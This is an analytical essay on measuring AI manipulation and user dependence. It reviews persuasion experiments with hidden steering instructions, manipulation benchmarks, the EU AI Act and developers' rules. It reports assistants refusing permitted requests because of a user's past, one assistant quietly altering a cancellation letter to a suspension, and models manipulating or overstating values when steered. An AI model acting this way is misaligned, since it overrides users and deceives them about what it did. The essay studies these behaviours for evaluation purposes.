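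A single conversation can be long enough to show a pattern. Some of the most worrying conversations ran to more than 100 exchanges. The potential for distorting beliefs usually grew as a conversation went on, while the potential for distorting values and actions usually stayed level. Sharma and colleagues think the effects can also compound between conversations, since someone who acts on a distorted belief may end up in circumstances that reflect it. For instance, a woman who leaves her partner because of an assistant's mistaken verdict has one fewer person to consult the next time she needs advice.

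Their definition covers what happens to people, not what they are able to do. They give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but is no worse off because they have GPS. By the same reasoning, the caring son isn't disempowered while his assistant keeps giving him good answers, even if he could manage very little alone. A relational theorist would want to know about his loss of ability before the assistant stops working.

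### When the assistant relies on the past

A long relationship also changes what the assistant does. Many assistants now remember earlier conversations, so users don't have to explain themselves again. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes a risk that is the reverse of sycophancy, in which an assistant with a long memory may weigh what the user used to want too heavily against what the user wants now.

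Yang collected 118 public reports of how assistants handle their history with users. In one, an assistant refused a user's request for a last image prompt, listing the user's earlier "final" attempts that day and calling the request procrastination. In another, an assistant refused a technical task and cited an unrelated remark about poor sleep.

Yang then ran an experiment with 360 people to compare two ways an assistant might override an instruction. When it resisted openly, fewer people completed the task, but those who did sent letters that did what they had asked. When it quietly wrote a letter suspending an arrangement instead of cancelling it, 75% sent the letter, including 11 people who said at the end that they wanted to cancel. Someone who read only the letter would find nothing wrong with it, so a tester has to compare it with the instruction.

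An assistant that relies on a user's past can also protect his autonomy. A man with a policy of ignoring his desire for revenge on his ex-wife may be grateful if his assistant reminds him of that policy before he sends her a furious message. Yang says an assistant may hold a user to a rule if he has asked it to, but shouldn't enforce its own idea of who he is. A tester can easily check for this by sending the same request from an account with a long history and from a new one. If only the first account gets a refusal or an altered message, she can examine what in the history made the difference and whether the user had agreed to its being used that way.

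### Who becomes a heavy user?

Heavy users may have been lonely or distressed before they started using the app. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found that people who used companion chatbots more had smaller social networks, and noted that they might be either withdrawing from others or filling a gap that already existed.

Such differences can be large even if chatbots have no effect. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 200 are lonely, and a chatbot that doesn't change how lonely anyone is. Half of the lonely people become heavy users, but only 10% of the others do. Of the resulting 180 heavy users, 100 (56%) are lonely. Of the 820 light users, 12% are lonely. Heavy users are therefore more than four times as likely to be lonely as light users.

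Measuring loneliness at the start helps, but it doesn't account for changes in someone's life during the study. A participant whose marriage ends in the second week may feel lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty over a longer period in *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. After accounting for earlier wellbeing and current use, they found no direct link between how intensively people used chatbots at the start and their later wellbeing.

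People who were still heavily engaged after a year spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But this indirect link was tiny. Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense would have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route (0.17 × 0.14). Zhang and colleagues measured current chatbot use and time with others in the same survey, so they can't show which came first. For example, a person who moves to a new city may lose her friends and then turn to a chatbot.

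The evidence so far fits this rival explanation at least as well as the idea that chatbots cause dependence. Both could be true, since loneliness may lead people to a chatbot that then makes it harder to find company. Even if the rival explanation is right, a company would still be responsible if its product left isolated people worse off. Xu and colleagues use the term "pathogenic vulnerability" for harm that comes from an attempt to help, such as when a chatbot meant to relieve loneliness displaces the friendships that would have relieved it.

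### What a relationship test would have to show

Heavy use is compatible with excellent judgment, as anyone who checks a dictionary every day can confirm. To support the relational claim, a study would have to show that:

- people judge worse without the assistant than they would if they had never used it
- they have lost an ability that they still need
- the assistant caused the loss
- the individual exchanges would have passed the other tests.

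The last condition separates the relational claim from the ordinary one that bad advice does harm.

A suitable trial could recruit people who have just begun caring for a relative, before they have settled habits, and follow them for a year. Researchers would randomly give them one of four things:

1. an assistant that remembers them and answers their questions
2. the same assistant without any memory
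3. an assistant with a memory that asks what they would do before it answers
4. a good printed guide and a telephone advice line.

They would also randomly vary how many minutes a day people could use the assistants, to separate the effects of heavy use from the traits of people who choose it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) offers a partial model. Researchers randomly varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with people and tracked the results over 20 daily sessions.

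Every three months, participants would predict their own scores, then decide what to do in 20 described cases without their assistant or guide. Some cases would include confident but mistaken advice, to test whether people noticed. A final round a month after participants lost access to the assistants would show whether any loss in performance lasted. Nurses could check the assistants' answers before participants saw them, so that bad advice couldn't explain the results. Excluding participants afterwards because they had received bad answers would undo the random assignment.

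Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people in each group. If only 39% finished, as in the OpenAI trial, researchers would have to recruit more than 1,000 for each group. A larger sample doesn't correct for differences between the people who leave and those who stay, so researchers should pay everyone to take part in the final round, including those who stopped using their assistant months earlier.

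Suppose people with the printed guide get 15 cases right and people with either of the first two assistants get 12. The relational claim would then be correct, but the cause would be a steady supply of answers rather than the assistant's memory. If people whose assistant asked for their own view first also got 15, the company could easily fix the problem by having its assistant do the same. If only the assistant that remembered its users and just answered them produced the lower score, the continuing relationship would be the cause. If all four groups got 15 at every level of use, testers would have good reason to think they could judge an assistant one conversation at a time, at least for this kind of advice.

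## Should a test examine the method or the result?

A test can measure propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, or efficacy, which is how far its messages change people's beliefs or behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues measured both in their study of companion apps. They counted the manipulative replies to users who said goodbye, and ran experiments to find out whether such replies kept people talking. Counting tactics needs only transcripts, while measuring efficacy can take thousands of people, so developers would save a lot of money if propensity reliably predicted efficacy.

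The choice also divides the theories. The reasons test examines how an influence worked, while Tarsney's definitions consider only where it led.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues measured both propensity and efficacy in Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. The studies included 3,749 people in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India.

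Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, for example, some said whether police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they compared two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

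- Explicit steering: the model had a hidden aim, to move the person towards one side, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- Non-explicit steering: the model had a hidden aim but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive people or invent information.
- Information cards: the person read cards that favoured one side and didn't talk to an AI.

Participants gave their opinion again after at least five exchanges with the model or after reading the cards. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if someone who started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint of the scale, and as strengthened if someone who started neutral or in agreement moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

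Participants could then act on their opinion by making a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser, or by committing money. They could donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group, invest a smaller bonus in their chosen funds, or give up some of their payment for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and they told participants the truth at the end.

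The percentages below come from the study's counts.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped belief | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: flipped belief | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 49% | 42% | 17% |
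| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: flipped belief | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened belief | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The model had its largest effects in finance, where the odds of a flipped belief were 3.4 times as high with explicit steering as with the cards. Finance was also the only subject where the model clearly affected what people did with their money. In health, the model without instructions to manipulate did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training made it less engaging on medical topics. The health cards may also have been unusually persuasive, since they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements.

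Results in India differed clearly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often in the policy and health studies but were more willing to make commitments and spend money. Testers would have missed this difference if they had measured only beliefs or studied only Americans.

### More tactics, but little more success

An AI judge checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging an out-group, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the user's perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. But the two conditions did not differ clearly on any of the four policy outcomes.

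This is the main evidence that propensity doesn't consistently predict efficacy, but it has two weaknesses. First, the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows how many more the model used in the health conversations, where the instructions to manipulate made a clear difference to both belief measures. Second, the policy result is imprecise. Explicit steering flipped about 3 percentage points more beliefs than non-explicit steering, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to +9, so the extra tactics may have had a moderate effect that the study was too small to detect.

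Akbulut and colleagues also compared individual conversations and found that people changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These correlations don't show which tactics work, because the researchers did not assign the tactics at random. A model might appeal to guilt only after a user has resisted its other arguments, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped.

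The judge is another source of error. It was correct on about 95% of clear examples. On a harder set of replies, all flagged by an earlier version of the judge, it matched the human verdict only 57% of the time. In a small exercise with harder cases, its chance-corrected agreement with experts was 0.15.

### What this means for theories about method

A reasons theorist can accept all of this. Someone who tells a lie that nobody believes has still lied, and the theory does not imply that guilt trips work better than evidence. Akbulut and colleagues similarly say that manipulation always involves a "process harm", because it fails to respect the person's deliberation, and that it may also lead to a harmful outcome.

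The finding does give a reason not to use the number of tactics to estimate how many people a model will sway. In the policy studies, the model that used fewer tactics swayed almost as many people. It may have used honest arguments, but it may also have left out important facts, and the eight tactics don't include one-sided omission. A model with a hidden aim could manipulate people by Breakey's standard in every conversation and still get a perfect score from the judge.

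The efficacy figures don't measure harm either. The researchers call them "persuasive efficacy" because they include changes of mind that good arguments produced. The researchers didn't measure what participants would have endorsed with full information. If the model led a participant to switch from the risky fund to the safe one, she might have endorsed that choice with full information, and Tarsney's definition would then not count the influence as manipulative.

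A better experiment would vary only the tactics. The same model could argue for the same side with the same facts, but add appeals to guilt for half of the participants. Detecting a rise from 46% to 51% in the share of beliefs that flipped would take about 1,600 people in each group, roughly three times as many as contributed to the policy comparison. A third group would read balanced evidence, to show whether the appeals to guilt moved people towards or away from an informed view.

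### Benchmarks without people

Benchmarks avoid the cost of such experiments by having another AI play the user, which can change the result. When Akbulut and colleagues had a model play the participants in policy conversations, the rate of manipulative replies rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering. A model told simply to help the simulated person decide used a manipulative tactic in 1.9% of replies.

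*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing between pension investments. A judge rated the four-turn conversations from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, and the researchers also scored how well the simulated user resisted. Four models averaged more than 30 points out of 150. All four were among the five most capable models with general capability scores, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, scored much lower for manipulation, so capable models need not be manipulative.

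Resistance fell as the total manipulation score rose, with a correlation of −0.89. This seems to contradict the Google DeepMind result, but GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversations, so it may have responded to the same cues in both roles. The correlation also comes from 65 averages, which hide most of the variation between conversations.

The benchmark is more useful for showing that a simple count of manipulative tactics hides differences between them. Each extra point for faking authority was associated with a 0.126 drop in resistance on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.033 for sycophantic feedback. Because faked authority was rare and sycophantic feedback common, a developer who reduced the total by removing mild flattery might leave the most effective tactics in place.

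*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) investigated whether a model that manipulates in one task also does so in others. The researchers ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including one where a model sold products with known defects and another where it argued for a false claim before a panel of AI jurors. They ranked the models by how manipulative they were in each of the first five settings. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales.

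That average probably understates how consistent the models are. The debate score measured how far the jurors changed their minds, which is efficacy, while the sales score counted false or misleading answers, which is propensity. Without the debates, the average correlation among the other four settings rises to about 0.26, though that figure is also uncertain because there were only six models. The results are consistent with a weak general tendency to manipulate but hard to reconcile with a strong one.

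Instructions made a large difference in some settings. In a bargaining game, two copies of a model each stated how much they valued some tokens, and a higher figure earned a larger share. Zaman and colleagues counted how often the models overstated their value by more than 10%. When the instructions prohibited this, no model did it. With no guidance, the rate ranged from 1% to 47%, and with explicit permission, from 30% to 59%. In sales, by contrast, the quality of the product mattered more than the instructions. Someone testing a sales chatbot should therefore test it with both good and bad products, and shouldn't rely on a score from a different task.

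### The EU's ban, element by element

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act covers both method and result. The European Commission explained the ban in guidelines published in February 2025. It applies only if four conditions hold together, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
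2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The first condition is easy to check. It means both the company that supplies a chatbot and the business that uses it can break the law.

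Although the second condition says "purposefully", the guidelines apply it to manipulative techniques that a system picks up in training even if nobody intended it to, and they cite Carroll and colleagues on this point. They exclude incidental manipulation if the supplier has taken suitable precautions. False statements that a model makes by mistake may also be exempt, for instance if the supplier has warned users and doesn't intend the system for sensitive areas such as health. A checker would need transcripts to find the techniques, and the supplier's records to judge its precautions.

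The third condition comes closest to a theory of autonomy. According to the guidelines, an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and possibly the system's effects on one's own behaviour. This resembles the full information in the endorsement test, but it concerns what people understood when they decided, not what they would conclude later. The guidelines also describe manipulation as typically leading people to decisions they might not have made if "fully aware of the influences at play", which is close to the history test.

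Following EU consumer law, the guidelines generally require regulators to show only that a technique is likely to affect an average member of the group it reaches, not that it changed a particular person's decision. Experiments like Google DeepMind's can supply part of this evidence. Under non-explicit steering, 62% of people who had preferred the other fund switched, compared with 35% of those who read cards. So at least 27 in every 100 people in the steered group made a choice they would not have made after reading the cards.

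A chatbot that leads more people to buy a fund may also have helped them understand it better. A tester could check this by quizzing them about fees and risks. Suppose a bank's chatbot raises the share of customers who buy a fund from 30% to 45%, while the share who can state its annual fee falls from 70% to 40%. The chatbot has probably impaired their decisions. If the share who can state the fee instead rises to 90%, the extra sales look more like the result of honest persuasion.

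None of the four tests includes the fourth condition, significant harm. According to the guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking isn't likely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The ban therefore doesn't apply, although a reasons theorist would object to the technique. A legislator might reasonably reserve this ban for serious cases, since a company that breaks it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

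The condition also makes small losses harder to address. The guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant, but also say the effects on individuals should always be significant. A chatbot that tricked a million people out of €10 each might therefore escape the ban. Consumer law could still apply, because it has no such threshold.

A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness doesn't count as such a vulnerability, on the grounds that anyone may experience it, but exploiting it can still break Article 5(1)(a). Xu and colleagues would object to Article 5(1)(b)'s focus on groups instead of situations.

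### The dispute over "subliminal techniques"

An earlier draft of Article 5(1)(a) mentioned only subliminal techniques, and people disagreed about what these were. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two definitions. Under the narrow one, a technique is subliminal if people are unaware of the stimulus itself, such as an image shown too briefly to notice. The Commission's briefings gave the hypothetical example of an inaudible sound that keeps a lorry driver at the wheel for too long.

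Bermúdez and colleagues argue that a ban on such stimuli would achieve little. The stimuli have weak, very brief effects and seem to trigger only actions that the person already intends. Some people can also notice a stimulus that others cannot. The narrow definition also leaves out most of the influence that worries people. For example, Uber told drivers who wanted to stop work that they were only a few dollars short of an arbitrary earnings target. The drivers could read the message, but they may not have realised how it influenced them.

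Bermúdez and colleagues propose a broad definition, under which a technique is subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, how it works, or its effects on them. One objection is that this might cover nearly every chatbot, because hardly anyone knows how a chatbot influences them. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that a "technique" must produce this unawareness predictably, and that the ban applies only to techniques that also distort behaviour and cause harm. Huawei funded their work, but the broad definition would expose technology companies to more scrutiny.

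The Commission's guidelines adopt nearly the same three kinds of unawareness, although most of their examples are still hidden images and sounds. The dispute matters less now because the final Act also names manipulative and deceptive techniques. Recital 29, which explains the ban, covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so an open guilt trip could fall under the ban if it met the other conditions.

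### The Act at the end of 2026

According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025 and the Commission's guidelines are not binding. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Earlier that summer, the EU approved a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which delays some requirements, simplifies others for smaller organisations, and adds restrictions on sexual deepfakes (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*).

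Those restrictions took effect on 2 December 2026. The new text, quoted by Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, bans systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A checker needs to establish what the system produced and whether the person explicitly consented. The clause doesn't mention distorted decisions or significant harm, so it should be much easier to enforce than the ban on manipulation.

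### The Code of Practice and developers' own rules

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four named risks from their most powerful models, including harmful manipulation. This risk concerns models that could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, which is closer to Benn and Lazar's worry about power over a population than to any theory of personal autonomy. Akbulut and colleagues read both the Act and the Code as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. An evaluator would test for it by instructing a model to manipulate people and measuring how well it succeeds, as in the explicit steering condition.

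Google DeepMind's own safety rules take a similar approach. In September 2025, the company added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability thresholds for dangerous models. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it could substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm would be likely to result. The company first published efficacy results for Gemini 3 Pro, and Akbulut and colleagues later added the counts of tactics.

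OpenAI moved in the other direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the capabilities tracked under its Preparedness Framework and left the subject to its rules on how models behave and how customers may use them. The 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibit a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, for example through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. This rule is close to the reasons test, and it covers the omissions that Google DeepMind's eight tactics leave out. To check compliance, a tester would need a list of the relevant facts as well as the transcript.

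The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude also focuses on method. It permits Claude to influence people through evidence and sound argument, and to appeal to their emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It prohibits exploiting psychological weaknesses. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

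The disclosure rule resembles the history test, but it depends on how the influencer, rather than the person influenced, reacts to disclosure. Someone as self-serving as Werner's Egon might disclose his methods without embarrassment. A tester could avoid this problem by giving Claude's users the history test. For long-term use, the constitution accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. Checking whether users endorse their reliance would take follow-up interviews with regular users, ideally after some time without Claude.

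| Rule | Focus | Closest theory | Evidence a checker would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: techniques | Method | Reasons accounts, and the view that manipulation is covert | Transcripts, hidden instructions, and what users noticed |
| AI Act: informed decision | Method and result | Reflective endorsement, with some of the history test | A comparison group and a quiz about the options |
| AI Act: significant harm | Result | None of the four | Actual losses or injuries, or good evidence that they are likely |
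| Code of Practice | Result | Benn and Lazar on power over populations | Experiments with a model instructed to manipulate |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Result | Benn and Lazar on power over populations | Experiments on beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Method | Reasons accounts | Transcripts and a list of relevant facts |
| Anthropic's constitution: influence | Method | Reasons and historical accounts | Transcripts and users' reactions to disclosure |
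| Anthropic's constitution: reliance | Result | Reflective endorsement, applied to a relationship | Follow-up interviews with regular users |

A chatbot can comply with one of these rules and break another. The therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques against smoking is lawful on the Commission's reading of Article 5(1)(a), but it would break Anthropic's rule about legitimate influence. Conversely, a chatbot might give a man an accurate and balanced account of a risky investment, and he might then invest and lose his savings. The chatbot would comply with the rules about method. It would not break the EU's ban either, because the harm didn't come from a manipulative technique. But a tester who recorded only how many people invested and how much they lost would count his loss against the chatbot.

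## One example put through all four tests

Dana, an invented saver, keeps her retirement money in an index fund, which cheaply copies the whole stock market. She wonders about a managed fund, in which a professional picks the investments, and puts the probability that it would suit her better at 0.40. After talking to a chatbot, she puts it at 0.75. Her informed view, meaning the probability she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions, depends on the version of the story:

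- Version A: The company has secretly instructed the chatbot to sell the managed fund, and the chatbot never mentions the high fees. Dana's informed view is 0.30.
- Version B: The fund is cheap, and its manager would move her money into safer investments as she nears retirement, which she would forget to do. Her informed view is 0.80. But the chatbot doesn't mention this advantage. Dana's husband died in the spring, and it keeps asking how she will cope alone if the market falls.
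- Version C: Her informed view is again 0.80, and the chatbot's advice is honest and balanced. But Dana has consulted it every day for a year, and she no longer trusts any judgment of her own.
- Version D: Everything is as in version C, except that Dana has not become dependent.

### Applying the tests

The endorsement test compares how far Dana is from her informed view before and after she talks to the chatbot. In version A, she starts 0.10 away (0.40 − 0.30) and ends 0.45 away (0.75 − 0.30), so the chatbot fails. If she would otherwise have kept the index fund and now switches, it has also led her to a choice she would regard as worse. In the other versions, the distance shrinks from 0.40 to 0.05, so the chatbot passes. On this comparison, it would have passed even if it had made her certain, since she would then be only 0.20 away.

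The story gives Dana's informed view as 0.80, but a real tester of Version C would have to find it out. If the tester gave Dana a file of evidence, Dana might well ask the chatbot what to make of it, so the tester would need to estimate Dana's informed view from similar people or from aims Dana recorded a year earlier.

For the history test, the tester tells Dana how the chatbot influenced her. In version A, the tester should reveal the sales instruction before the fees, because the fees are also evidence against the fund. If Dana's estimate falls as soon as she hears about the instruction, she is reacting to the method. If it falls only when she hears about the fees, she may just be learning something new about the fund. Either way, she will probably give up her new belief, so the chatbot probably fails. In version B, we don't know how she would react. She might reject the whole idea, or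 be angry with the chatbot and still want the fund. In versions C and D, she has little reason to reject a belief that came from honest advice. In version C, the tester should also show Dana how her habits changed over the year, but she might not trust her own reaction to that either.

Versions A and B don't include enough facts to apply the relationship test. The tester would have to know whether the chatbot gives the fees when someone asks, and whether it drops the subject when Dana wants to wait. Version C fails because Dana no longer trusts her own judgment, though this doesn't show that the chatbot caused the change. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults associated dependence on AI with fading abilities and lost confidence, but such accounts can't establish which came first. Version D probably passes, unless the company makes it hard to leave.

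Version A fails the reasons test because a well-informed friend would have mentioned the fees. Version B fails because the chatbot used fear and left out the fund's real advantage. Version D passes. Version C is harder to judge than its transcript suggests. Coders would find nothing wrong with the chatbot's arguments, but someone who doesn't trust her own judgment may have changed her mind only because the chatbot recommended the fund. If bad arguments would have moved her just as far, the quality of the arguments made no difference.

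| Version | Endorsement | History | Relationship | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hidden sales instruction, no fees | Fails | Probably fails; depends on her reaction | Depends on how it handles questions and refusals | Fails |
| B: fear after a bereavement | Passes | Depends on her reaction | Depends on how it handles questions and refusals | Fails |
| C: honest advice, lost self-trust | Passes | Probably passes; depends on her reaction | Fails | Depends on whether the arguments moved her |
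| D: honest advice, no dependence | Passes | Probably passes; depends on her reaction | Probably passes; depends on how easily she can leave | Passes |

### Why the verdicts differ

In version B, the endorsement test passes the chatbot because Dana ended up close to her informed view, and the reasons test fails it because of how she got there. Learning more about Dana wouldn't settle this disagreement, but learning about other customers might narrow it. Suppose the chatbot uses fear to move every bereaved customer from 0.40 to 0.75, and that the informed view is 0.80 for half of them and 0.30 for the other half. The endorsement test would fail the chatbot for the half at 0.30.

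The average distance from the informed view would hide this, because it is 0.25 both before the conversation, (0.40 + 0.10) / 2, and after it, (0.05 + 0.45) / 2. A tester who looked only at the average would clear a chatbot that had led half of its bereaved customers badly astray. If 60% of those customers, rather than half, had an informed view of 0.30, the average distance would rise from 0.22 to 0.29, and the tester would notice a problem.

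Versions C and D could contain the same conversation about the fund. A defender of the endorsement test can say that nobody manipulated Dana in either version, and that her dependence is a separate harm. A relational theorist can reply that wearing down someone's judgment is one way manipulation works, and that a year of honest answers did this to Dana. They could still agree on what the company should do. Since the advice was already good, the company would have to change how the assistant is used day to day, for instance by having it ask for Dana's opinion before giving its own.

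Version A could also pass the relationship test while failing the others. A chatbot might answer every question about fees truthfully and let customers leave whenever they like, but mislead everyone who doesn't think to ask.

### From Dana to 200 customers

Tarsney's definitions concern what a statement tends to do, so one customer's result isn't enough to judge a system. Suppose 200 people talk to the chatbot, their average distance from their informed views rises from 0.20 to 0.27, and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error of the average change is 0.25 / √200, or about 0.018. The rise of 0.07 is about four standard errors, so it would be very unlikely if the true average change were zero. The 95% confidence interval for the average change is about 0.035 to 0.105.

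This rules out bad luck in choosing participants, but it doesn't show that the chatbot caused the rise. News of a crash in share prices that week might have driven everyone towards managed funds. Suppose a control group of 200 people who never discussed funds moved from 0.20 to 0.25. The chatbot's effect would then be only 0.02, less than the standard error of the difference between the groups (0.025).

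The average distance from people's informed views may also grow without any influence if carelessness makes their second answers a little more erratic, because a person who starts exactly at her informed view can only move away from it. Researchers can estimate how much growth to expect by having a control group answer the same questions twice.

Different questions need different control groups. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, more than a quarter of decisions moved to a harmful option even with the neutral chatbot. If researchers had tested only the chatbot with a hidden aim, they would have attributed all such moves to that aim. But every participant talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the neutral one caused any of the harmful moves. Testing that requires a control group that gets no advice.

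An average can also combine very different reactions. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people to rate their belief after every message from a persuasive model. About half barely changed their ratings, while the rest changed them a lot early on and then drifted partly back. If half of the 200 customers didn't move at all, the average rise among the rest would be 0.14. The drift is also a reason to ask the customers again some days later.

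*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) applies something like the endorsement test to groups. Its standard comes from earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then give their opinions again. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six language models, and most of these participants discussed policies from those polls. Among those who did, average opinions tended to change in the same direction as in the polls. People assigned to chat about travel showed no such pattern, so merely using a chatbot doesn't explain the result.

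This method is much cheaper than giving every participant a file of evidence, but it compares only averages. The polls had brought people's opinions closer together, but the conversations with models did not. Hewitt and colleagues also left out subjects such as immigration, where the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Nobody has held a poll on Dana's fund.

### One study for all four tests

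A single study could collect the evidence for all four tests if it randomly assigned people with savings to eight groups of 200:

| Conversation or activity | What follows | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a hidden sales instruction | Nothing new for a week | How far the hidden influence moves people |
| Chatbot with a hidden sales instruction | Disclosure of how it worked | Whether people reject the result |
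| Honest chatbot | Nothing new for a week | How far good reasons move people |
| Honest chatbot | Disclosure of how it worked | How much disclosure alone puts people off |
| Chat about travel | A week with balanced evidence | The informed view |
| Chat about travel | Nothing new for a week | Changes that happen without advice |
| Honest assistant every day for three months | Decisions without help | Effects of a long relationship |
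| Word games every day for three months | Decisions without help | Changes that happen without an assistant |

The measurements would come in this order:

1. A week before the conversation, everyone rates the fund and records their aims, the people they consult about money and the methods of influence they would accept. They also predict their score on a financial quiz and take it.
2. They have their conversation, or begin their daily activity.
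3. Immediately after a conversation, they rate the fund again and make a choice with real money. Then they say what they think the chatbot was trying to achieve.
4. The researchers give some of them the disclosure or the evidence.
5. A week later, they rate the fund and choose again, and the researchers tell everyone who had a conversation the full truth.
6. After three months, the people with a daily activity take a similar quiz and again predict their scores.

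The real choice matters because people's beliefs don't always match their actions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to another person's, but neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money. The financial version could follow the study by Akbulut and colleagues, in which participants locked in a division of money between two funds before they learned that they could stake a bonus on it.

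Disclosure has to come after the first ratings because people can't forget it, and it can make them suspicious of the evidence they read next. The suspicion can also extend to AI assistants in general. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people who had received no warnings during the conversation rated AI assistants' honesty about their aims at 5.03 out of 7 at the start of the study and 4.52 after the researchers revealed the hidden aim. Their comfort with acting on AI advice without checking it fell from 3.29 to 2.99. People who had heard such a disclosure might then use an assistant quite differently for the next three months.

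Separate groups avoid this problem. The people who read the evidence never talk to the sales chatbot, so neither its arguments nor the disclosure can affect their informed views. The researchers would match each person who talked to the chatbot with readers who had similar aims, savings and first ratings, and use those readers' answers to predict that person's informed view. The long-term groups use only an honest assistant, so the researchers have no deception to reveal and needn't leave anyone deceived for three months.

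For the reasons test, coders would judge the transcripts, and the researchers would check whether the sales chatbot moved people further than the honest one. Coding alone isn't enough. *The Hidden Puppet Master* scored its conversations for manipulation or persuasion using four automated methods, and none of the scores tracked how far people's beliefs moved.

The long follow-up would tell versions C and D apart. In *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. In two of the three groups, people became less comfortable asking other people for advice. A relational theorist would look for that kind of change, but all three groups used a chatbot, so the study can't show that the chatbot caused it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* has a comparison group that played word games instead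 of using a chatbot. The researchers in that trial also waited until the end to ask for permission to collect the chat logs, since people might talk differently if they expected someone to read their chats.

### What the study would cost

At Google DeepMind's rate of $20 an hour, paying the 1,200 people in the short groups for 90 minutes each would cost $36,000. The 400 people in the long groups would each spend ten minutes a day for 90 days, or 15 hours in total, and paying them would cost $120,000. More than three-quarters of the payments to participants would therefore go toward evidence for the relationship test. Google DeepMind lost about 10% of its participants in five days. If the long groups lost the same share as OpenAI's month-long trial, researchers would have to recruit more than 500 people for each group to finish with 200.

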